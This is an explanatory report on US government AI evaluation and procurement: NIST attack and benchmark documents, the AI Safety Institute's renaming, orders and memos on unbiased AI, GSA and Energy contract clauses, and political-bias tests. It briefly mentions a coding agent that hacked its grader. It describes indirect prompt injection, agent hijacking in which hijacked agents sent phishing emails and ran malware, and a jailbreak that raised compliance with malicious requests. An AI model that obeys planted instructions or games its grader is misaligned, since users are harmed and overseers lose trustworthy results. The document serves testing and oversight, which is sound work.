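### A vocabulary of attacks

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), numbered AI 100-2, is the most precise of these documents. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it ends with a glossary. It distinguishes direct prompting attacks, in which the user tries to get past a model's restrictions, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as the hidden instruction in the applicant's bank statement. A contract that names indirect prompt injection requires the supplier to test the documents the chatbot receives as well as the chat window.

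A contract clause that cites the NIST report, or any other document, has to require the test itself and name the edition. The edition matters because NIST (2025) planned yearly updates and replaced the March 2025 file with a corrected one within weeks.

NIST warns in the report that an evaluation may understate the weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck than the testers could exploit. A buyer should therefore ask how long the testers worked and what skills they had, as well as what they found.

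The previous edition of NIST's report did use the word "alignment", listing "training for alignment" among the defences against hostile prompts. In this sense, an aligned model has learned to keep to its limits under attack, which is one of the seven meanings of alignment in Dönmez and Falenska's survey.

### The AI 800 series

NIST's advice on testing the most capable models is in a newer series, most of it still in draft. AI 800-1 covers how developers should handle the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. In that draft, NIST asks developers to measure the risk before releasing a model and to delay release until the risk is under control. AI 800-1 would not cover harm that a model caused through its own badly chosen goals.

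AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are. Reliability matters to a buyer because an agent that succeeds on average may still fail when given the same task again.

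Government testers elsewhere treat benchmarks and red teaming as separate activities. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, does not cover adversarial probing. It also excludes automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it classes them as a form of red teaming. A supplier could therefore follow the guide closely without doing any adversarial testing of its product.

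AI 800-3 is about statistics, and it bears directly on acceptance tests. NIST's *New Report* presents it as a way to make benchmark results more valid. The problem is that a benchmark score describes the questions on the test, while a buyer cares about all the similar questions that users might ask. NIST calls accuracy on that larger group "generalized accuracy" and estimates it with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, if p is the chance of a correct answer, then

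log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

NIST tested a statistical method for measuring accuracy on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks. The method treats the test questions as a sample from a larger population, estimates how much their difficulty varies, and calculates a model's expected accuracy and its margin of error. NIST found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that do not use regression.

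The acceptance test in the earlier example requires a chatbot to answer 98% of 500 questions about housing benefit correctly. If those questions are a random sample of what residents ask, a chatbot that would answer exactly 98% of all such questions correctly will fail about four times in ten by chance. One that would answer only 97% correctly will pass about one time in nine. A contract can reduce both errors by using more questions, or it can state how confident the buyer must be that the true accuracy is above 98%.

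NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns "uplift", the help that a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

| Document | Status | What "alignment" means in it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | People's decisions fit the intended aims and values |
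| AI 600-1, generative AI | Final, July 2024 | The draft listed misaligned goals as a risk; the final definition does not |
| AI 100-2, attacks | 2025 edition, corrected April 2025 | In the previous edition, training that resists hostile prompts |
| AI 800-1, misuse | Second draft, January 2025 | Outside its subject, which is misuse by people |
| AI 800-2, benchmarks | First draft, comments closed March 2026 | Outside its subject |
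| AI 800-3, statistics | Published | Outside its subject |
| SP 2400-801, uplift | First draft, November 2026 | Outside its subject |

The last document doesn't follow the numbering because "AI" was dropped from both its title and its series. NIST has had to change its vocabulary repeatedly since the start of 2025, so readers can check whether the tests changed too.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

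The first change, which *Wired* reported in March 2025, was to the research agreement for members of the consortium around NIST's AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that members should bring. It asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", and dropped earlier work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. The agreement sets out which research the government wants from members, so a laboratory that had planned to test for unequal treatment of groups lost its clearest invitation to do so.

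In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from rival countries. The institute had already been testing for cyber and biological risks. In December 2024 it and its British counterpart published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

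| | AI Safety Institute on o1 | CAISI on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One US model, before release, compared with earlier models | Three released Chinese models, compared with four US models |
| Subjects | Biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption |
| Example of the design | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 19 benchmarks across the subjects |
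| Example of a result | o1 solved 45%, and the best earlier model 35% | The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark |
| Pass mark | None | None |

The subjects evaluated changed considerably. CAISI assessed cost and market share, which are unrelated to safety in any of the senses described so far, and counted how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. Lutnick presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI.

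The security tests changed much less. In January 2025, still under its old name, the institute studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The best existing attack on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks that the institute's red team wrote for this model raised the figure to 81%. CAISI used the same kind of test on DeepSeek eight months later. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey the planted instructions as agents built on the US models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

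CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so these figures don't reflect any filters a seller might add. A city buying a finished chatbot would need to repeat the test on that product.

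Adversarial testing of US products also continued. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that an attack combining them succeeded about half the time. The new priorities came from a new administration, which would probably have imposed them whatever the institute was called. They affected which models and topics the institute wrote about publicly more than how it measured attacks.

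### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters.

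NIST renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* the next day. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One of its projects has continued through both name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test whose subject the government chose. Scale AI built it under a research agreement that the two sides announced in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute.

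DualChem has 600 questions about work such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts chose questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, since earlier benchmarks had relied on plainly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. This part is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Scale also examined propensity by looking at when the models answered or refused. It expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

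Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. It sets no pass mark, and its head of policy told FedScoop that policy decisions belong to the government. Scale sells evaluation services and hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in the method. The finding is still useful to a buyer because it suggests that a model's ability to recognise danger is poor evidence that it will refuse.

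NIST still applies the word "safety" to a programme whose first tasks measure how well a model performs. Defense One (2026) describes the new AI Technology Evaluation as a voluntary programme for "AI model safety analysis". In the first tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, using data they have not seen before. A developer could take part and truthfully tell a customer that its model had been through a NIST safety analysis, yet have no evidence about attacks or dangerous requests.

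The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the order does not alter earlier regulations, contracts or technical documents. Wiley expects the new term to appear in solicitations, however, and warns that federal language could diverge from the language of state laws and international standards. According to Giella, California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that sells the same chatbot to California and the federal government may need two sets of definitions.

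The legal definition could still change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. Until a new definition becomes law, a contracting officer who writes "the vendor shall evaluate all Super Intelligence" should attach the existing one. Otherwise, a supplier could argue that it has no such product to test, because the industry ordinarily uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

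## The federal memo on unbiased AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). He told federal agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", and to charge vendors for decommissioning when an agency ends a contract over non-compliance. On 11 December OMB issued purchasing instructions for the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025).

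M-26-04 adds to M-25-22 and covers any LLM an agency buys, whatever the use, including those that the high-impact tests in M-25-21 don't apply to. A housing office that uses a model only to polish letters, for example, doesn't face those tests, but it must still ask the vendor for documents.

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The model must also prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

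Trump's order gives three examples of bias, and two of them concern pictures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Vikings, and another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. But the order defines an LLM by its natural-language responses, so each agency has to decide whether to apply the principles to an image generator. When OMB restated the neutrality principle, it dropped the words "such as DEI". A contract that copies the memo therefore doesn't name any ideology, although the order does.

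### A buyer's alignment specification

In the memo, OMB lets agencies ask for more information to make sure a model "will align with" the principles, and advises them to check "the alignment of such models" before using free open-source ones. In both places, alignment means agreement with the buyer's written principles, not with the intentions of developers or users.

The difference from research usage is smaller than it looks, because the principles also describe intended behaviour, like the documents that developers write to guide training. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two of these documents. Anthropic wants Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach", and OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users towards "an agenda of its own". A developer could train a model on the order's principles in much the same way. The order also ties money to compliance, so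 it is fair to call it an alignment specification, though a poor one.

Its main weakness is the word "intentionally". Alignment researchers worry most about behaviour that nobody intended, such as the coding agent that hacked its grader. If a model picked up a political slant from its training text by accident, the developer would not have breached the ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements. The agency would have to rely on the rule that models must not "manipulate" responses, and the vendor could reply that manipulation implies a purpose.

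A developer may deliberately build in a partisan judgement if users can readily see it. The order lets vendors meet this part of the neutrality principle by disclosing evaluations, specifications or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. This part of the requirement therefore obliges vendors to be open about how a model behaves rather than to make it behave in a certain way.

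The principles can also conflict. If the evidence on a disputed question mostly supports one party's position, an accurate answer will help that party. According to the order's statement of purpose, models should not "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", which suggests that accuracy comes first. A contract that copies only the two principles omits that guidance.

Neither document contains a measure of success. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), an analysis of how governments regulate AI instructions written in ordinary language, finds that the federal framework does not clearly require anyone to evaluate a model's performance and provides no method for doing so.

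### What vendors have to disclose

OMB set two levels of disclosure. In every solicitation for an LLM, the agency must request:

- an acceptable use policy, which is another name for a usage policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of this. OMB does not specify how much detail a card needs. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) warns that vendors may respond with generic answers. She cites xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which did not contain the word "bias". A vendor could submit a card like that and still meet the minimum.

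An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that systems open to the public may need this extra level.

| Subject | What the agency may request |
|---|---|
| Training and operation | System prompts, content filters, red teaming, work done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with another government's rules |
| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and benchmark scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
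| Controls for the agency | Adjustable instructions, tools for comparing outputs, and features that show sources |
| Changes by a reseller | Filters, instructions or further training that the reseller added |

In M-26-04, OMB describes red teaming as a way of continuously assessing a model to "protect against incidents of bias in generated output". Bias is the only risk it lists, whereas M-24-18 suggested nine, including bias, weapons information and privacy. A red team following the newer description might ask loaded questions to see whether the model insults one party's voters, but it would have no reason to test whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a bank statement. OMB also tells agencies to limit their extra requests to matters "directly relevant to the Principles", so an officer who wants security results has to request them on some other basis.

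The memo's appendix uses "red-teaming" for bias, but the memo also includes the older meaning, because OMB again carried over its footnote about red-teaming AI capabilities.

The list includes content filters because they may hide a political judgement. A developer may regard a filter that blocks certain answers about race or sex as a guardrail, while the agency examines it as a possible source of bias. The request about other governments' rules would similarly cover changes that a developer made to satisfy the European Union or California.

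### What makes a breach expensive

OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the label supports termination for default, which means ending the contract because of the vendor's failure. The label also matters under the False Claims Act, the law behind the MORSECORP settlement, because a company can owe damages for a false statement that was material to the government's decision to pay. Courts do not treat the label as conclusive, however, and also consider whether the government would have withheld the money.

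Read literally, the OMB memo makes the documents material to the contract. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also ties materiality to the "minimum" and "enhanced" transparency requirements. A vendor that provided a card accurately disclosing its model's political slant would meet those requirements. The executive order is stricter because it tells agencies to require that the model comply, and to charge the vendor for decommissioning if it doesn't fix a fault within a reasonable period. A contracting officer who copied only OMB's materiality provision would make payment depend on the documents rather than on the model's compliance.

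Agencies need to add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. Hickok calls this a massive loophole because most leading developers already had contracts. xAI's 18-month deal, signed in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, could run until March 2027 without the new terms.

The memo does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. US law defines these systems by their use, such as intelligence work, command of forces or control of weapons, and excludes routine business such as payroll. The Pentagon as a whole is therefore not exempt. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, told buyers in October 2026 that compliance was mandatory.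 He sent them templates for choosing disclosures, writing solicitations and drafting contract terms.

M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. If it lapses, signed contracts would keep their terms, and agencies will still have to buy models that follow the principles, because the order has no end date. But they will no longer have OMB's list of what to ask for.

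### The Energy Department's contract steps

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, on 8 May, effective immediately. The letter applies when AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

Suppose an Energy office wants an assistant that answers questions from the public. The purchase would go through these steps:

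1. The contracting officer records that the purchase includes AI.
2. The office assesses the likely impact, including on privacy and civil rights. If the impact is high, the chief AI officer must agree in writing, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff must review the purchase.
3. The solicitation sets minimum accuracy and requires a plan for testing and reducing bias.
4. Before the assistant goes live, it must pass through validation tests for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness.
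5. The office adds the assistant to the department's AI inventory and updates the entry every year.

The letter restores a security test that M-26-04 omits. It also supplies a contract clause, "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles", that makes OMB's optional requests mandatory.

| Question | M-26-04 | Energy's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The LLM | AI systems and LLMs that the contractor supplies |
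| For which failure? | Bias and inaccuracy | Systematic ideological, demographic or viewpoint bias, and unreliable answers |
| By whom? | The vendor | The contractor |
| With how much effort? | No minimum | No minimum, but the contractor must re-verify compliance every year |
| What counts as passing? | No pass mark | No score; the government decides whether a failure is material |
| What follows from failing? | Possible termination if the vendor refuses to correct it | A repair at the contractor's expense, then withheld payment, suspended functions, a bad performance record or termination |

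The Department of Energy's rewrite of the neutrality principle is easier to test. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This definition does not mention intention, so it covers accidental slant, though a single bad answer probably would not violate it.

The contractor makes a stronger promise about neutrality than about accuracy. It "will ensure" that default responses do not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint, which reads as a guarantee. On accuracy, it promises only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers. If the assistant misstates a safety rule, the contractor can defend itself by pointing to its process. That defence is weaker if the assistant favours a political party. It is strange for a department responsible for nuclear weapons to accept weaker protection against factual errors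 than against bias.

Some of the clause's wording is likely to cause disputes. It calls for bias tests on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The contractor must describe, on request, the red teaming it "performed" before deployment, but the clause does not require it to perform any. The clause also omits decommissioning costs, which the order told agencies to include.

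Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors at every tier. The clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. The department postponed including these contracts because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and promised further guidance.

### How developers measure political bias

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that the order left developers unsure how to demonstrate compliance. Two developers published tests before OMB issued its memo. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's announcement with the administration's campaign against "woke AI", but Anthropic had been reporting an earlier, manual version of its test since February 2025, five months before the order.

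Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, from opposite political sides. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Another AI model grades the two replies on whether they are equally helpful and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused either request. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score for even-handedness.

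| Model | Did Anthropic include a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal, but it also found that system prompts can noticeably change the result, which makes the comparison with GPT-5 less certain. Newer models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

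Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 test, including its own answers. When Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Simple favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the scores, but the two models did apply different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do the task. Claude marked such pairs down, and the disagreement was largest for Llama 4. A contract that required a score of 95% would have to name the grader as well as the test.

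Paired prompts measure whether a model treats two sides alike, so a model could score well by defending a true claim and a false one with equal skill. This is a serious limitation for a buyer who must apply both principles. The test also uses only one prompt and one reply at a time, concentrates on US politics and gives every topic the same weight.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, looks for five faults:

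- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing without good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ordinary ChatGPT responses showed political bias, partly because few people ask political questions. The test leaves out web search, so it would miss a slant in the sources a model chose.

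Neither company set a pass mark. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as an improvement on its own test, while Anthropic's scores put it behind four competitors. Both results can be accurate because the tests count different faults.

Other researchers have found further kinds of bias to measure:

- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asks models to praise and criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and scores tone separately from helpfulness.
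- *ConsistencyAI* (2025) cites the order's two principles but tests whether factual answers stay the same for different demographic groups.
- *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading scheme and finds that neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. This supports OMB's advice that some purchases need benchmark results in several languages.
- Finke and Casper find that some systems play down their own makers' controversies, a bias that has nothing to do with party.

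OMB requests scores on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. Anthropic's system card reports a benchmark with this structure, which measures stereotypes about age, race, sex and other traits. It describes a forgetful person at a book club, aged either 22 or 78, and checks whether the model guesses when it has too little information. A vendor could offer this benchmark as evidence of compliance with the order, even though the order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it criticizes.

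Publishing a test makes it easier to check but also easier to train for. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the categories in Anthropic's test and used them to train a model to be more even-handed. This is a reasonable way to improve behaviour, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model handles questions unlike those in the test.

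### Who should do the grading

Hickok objects mainly to OMB letting vendors assess themselves. They choose the tests, report the scores and receive the complaints. She wants independent evaluation before purchase, and says the more than 20 procurement professionals she interviewed agreed. She also reports that a coalition including her own organisation told OMB that Grok had produced conspiratorial content and Holocaust-denial talking points, and that the administration kept expanding its use anyway. If so, better disclosure alone would not have stopped the expansion.

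Two of her criticisms need qualifying. M-26-04 does not mention independent evaluation, but it supplements M-25-22, so agencies must still test with their own data. The feedback channel leads to the vendor, but OMB also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report biased outputs, which members of the public do not have.

One argument for light disclosure is that the order told OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and leave room for different approaches. Resellers also often can't get detailed information from developers, and heavy paperwork favours vendors with large legal departments. Hickok answers that the public's rights and safety should outweigh the extra work. A better argument for light disclosure is that nobody has settled how to measure political bias. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition, and a test written into federal contracts now could entrench one company's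 choices.

Independent grading also gives power to whoever picks the grader. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other civil-society groups made this point about a later draft clause that would have let the government use its own benchmarks. They warned that officials could use undefined principles to pressure developers into changing their models for political reasons. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) similarly argues that contestable criteria turn federal contracting into a way to discipline developers. EPIC and its partners wanted the principles removed entirely. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to them.

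An agency could reduce both dangers by naming a published test in the solicitation and paying an outside laboratory to run it on the product as delivered. It could also publish the results, so that vendors and the public could see whether it treated every bidder alike. It would still have to choose a pass mark. On Anthropic's 2025 scores, GPT-5 would have passed at 85% but not at 90%, and neither the order nor the memo gives a contracting officer any basis for choosing between them.

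## The US contract clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy everything from office furniture to software. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for language models, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. M-26-04 leaves agencies to draft their own contract terms, but GSA's clause provides ready-made ones, including a right for the government to run its own tests on the product.

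GSA published two drafts before the version now in force. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, just after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The second appeared on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). At the end of September GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, an authorised departure from the acquisition regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use it immediately, before its effective date of 19 October.

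In the second draft, GSA changed the clause's title from one about safeguarding AI systems to one about safeguarding data. The new title fits better because most of the clause covers who may own, see, keep and delete government data. Only a few paragraphs cover how the model behaves, and GSA changed most of them between drafts.

| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
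| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Weaker guardrails | Report within seven days of identifying the change | The same | The same, for a "material change" |
| Unbiased AI principles | "Commercial efforts" to comply | "Ensure" compliance | Reasonable efforts at factual accuracy |
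| Government's own tests | Allowed, with no duty to disclose them | Allowed, with disclosure if the government cites bias for an adverse action | Allowed |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | The same | "At any time" |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

### The ban on refusals

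In the March draft, GSA proposed that an AI system must not refuse to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The government would also receive a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". Suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

Under that exception, two companies with the same policy on refusals could have had different duties, depending on where the developer had put the guardrails. Suppose a federal fraud investigator asks a model to write a convincing scam email for staff training. If a filter outside the model blocks the request, the supplier can switch the filter off. If the developer trained the model to decline such requests, the supplier could argue that it does not have to change anything.

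The ban also fit poorly with the draft's reporting requirement. A supplier that switched off the filter to comply would have weakened its "safety guardrails", a change the draft required it to report within a week. GSA did allow the parties to revise the paragraph containing the ban for an individual order, but not the unbiased AI principles or the government's testing rights.

Suppliers also disliked the licence. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warns that vendors might respond with costly "government-only" versions of their products. The safety test results a developer publishes for its commercial model might not apply to a version with different guardrails.

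GSA removed both the ban and the broad licence in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. An agency buying on those terms gets the ordinary product with its usual guardrails. Reports on the final clause do not mention GSA restoring the ban.

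The clause overrides any terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. For example, a supplier's usage policy that forbids users from probing the guardrails could not block a test that the clause allows.

### Reporting weaker guardrails

All three versions give the supplier seven calendar days to report a change that weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", increases biased output or makes answers less truthful. The supplier must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects it found.

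This provision is the closest in the clause to alignment in the research sense. "Behavioral constraints" could include a rule that an AI agent must ask permission before deleting files, as well as limits on what a chatbot will write. If an update made the agent less likely to ask, the supplier would have a change to report. But the provision does not forbid the update or set a minimum level of protection.

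The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that an agency therefore gets no advance warning and may have been using the weaker model for some time before it hears. This starting point also gives suppliers a reason not to compare the old and new versions, since a supplier that never does so may never identify a problem. In June, GSA's list of unbiased AI principles included a duty to keep evaluating outputs against verified factual sources, which would have reduced this incentive. GSA later cut the list, and the duty appears to have been removed with it.

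The final wording also gives suppliers more room to decide that a change isn't covered. The June draft covered "any change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance. The final version covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or has either of the other effects. If a supplier edited one line of a system prompt and the model became much easier to manipulate, the supplier might argue that the edit itself was not material.

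A contracting officer may be unable to tell whether guardrails have become weaker. Anthropic counts fewer refusals as an improvement on its political test, because a model that declines a harmless request is less useful. An officer who saw only the fall in refusals might think the developer had loosened its controls. Both readings are reasonable unless the contract includes a baseline, such as a set of harmful requests that the model must continue to refuse.

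Resellers may not know when a model has changed. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor often learns about a model change only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the reporting duty to changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover. Reports on the final clause do not mention such a limit, though resellers have some protection because the reporting period starts when the contractor identifies a change.

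Before replacing a model altogether, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The agency can then run the same cases on both. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the new model when it becomes available.

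Zava gives an example of how tight the timing can be. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the same day. A buyer that used the dashboard to compare models would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

### What remains of the unbiased AI principles

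GSA made the principles stricter before removing most of them. In March it asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and neutral. In June it dropped that qualification and required them to "ensure" compliance. It also removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and listed ways a supplier might introduce a political judgement, including through its choice of training data and its system prompts.

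Under the June draft, a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to a developer's commercial practices, including its content-moderation rules. Pullin and colleagues therefore advised contractors to record cases in which a model refused a relevant government request, as evidence of the technical limits they had faced.

The Coalition objected to both principles. It argued that no LLM can always be truthful, because factual errors are inherent in the technology, and asked for a "commercially reasonable efforts" standard instead. It called "neutral, nonpartisan" subjective and untestable. It also pointed out that neutrality depends largely on the underlying model, so a company that had configured its product perfectly could still be liable for the developer's training choices.

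The final clause drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". It requires "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and give priority to "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". An agency that complained about a false answer would therefore have to examine how the contractor built and tested the system, as well as the answer itself.

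The duty to acknowledge uncertainty may still be absolute. After the passage on reasonable efforts, GSA wrote "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, treats this as part of the reasonable-efforts duty, which is probably what GSA intended. But an agency could argue that the second "must" creates a separate duty, not limited to reasonable efforts, and that a confident answer to an unsettled question is a breach.

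The Energy Department's contractors guarantee neutrality but not accuracy. A company selling the same model through GSA promises reasonable efforts at accuracy and makes no separate promise of neutrality. It must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles when the government asks.

Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She told Will that it showed how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". But GSA could not abolish the principles, because they come from the president's order. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also welcomed the shorter text but warned that officials could still interpret it broadly to put political pressure on a vendor.

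### Testing for "safety" without defining it

The final clause lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any "other factors" it chooses. The March draft contained the same list.

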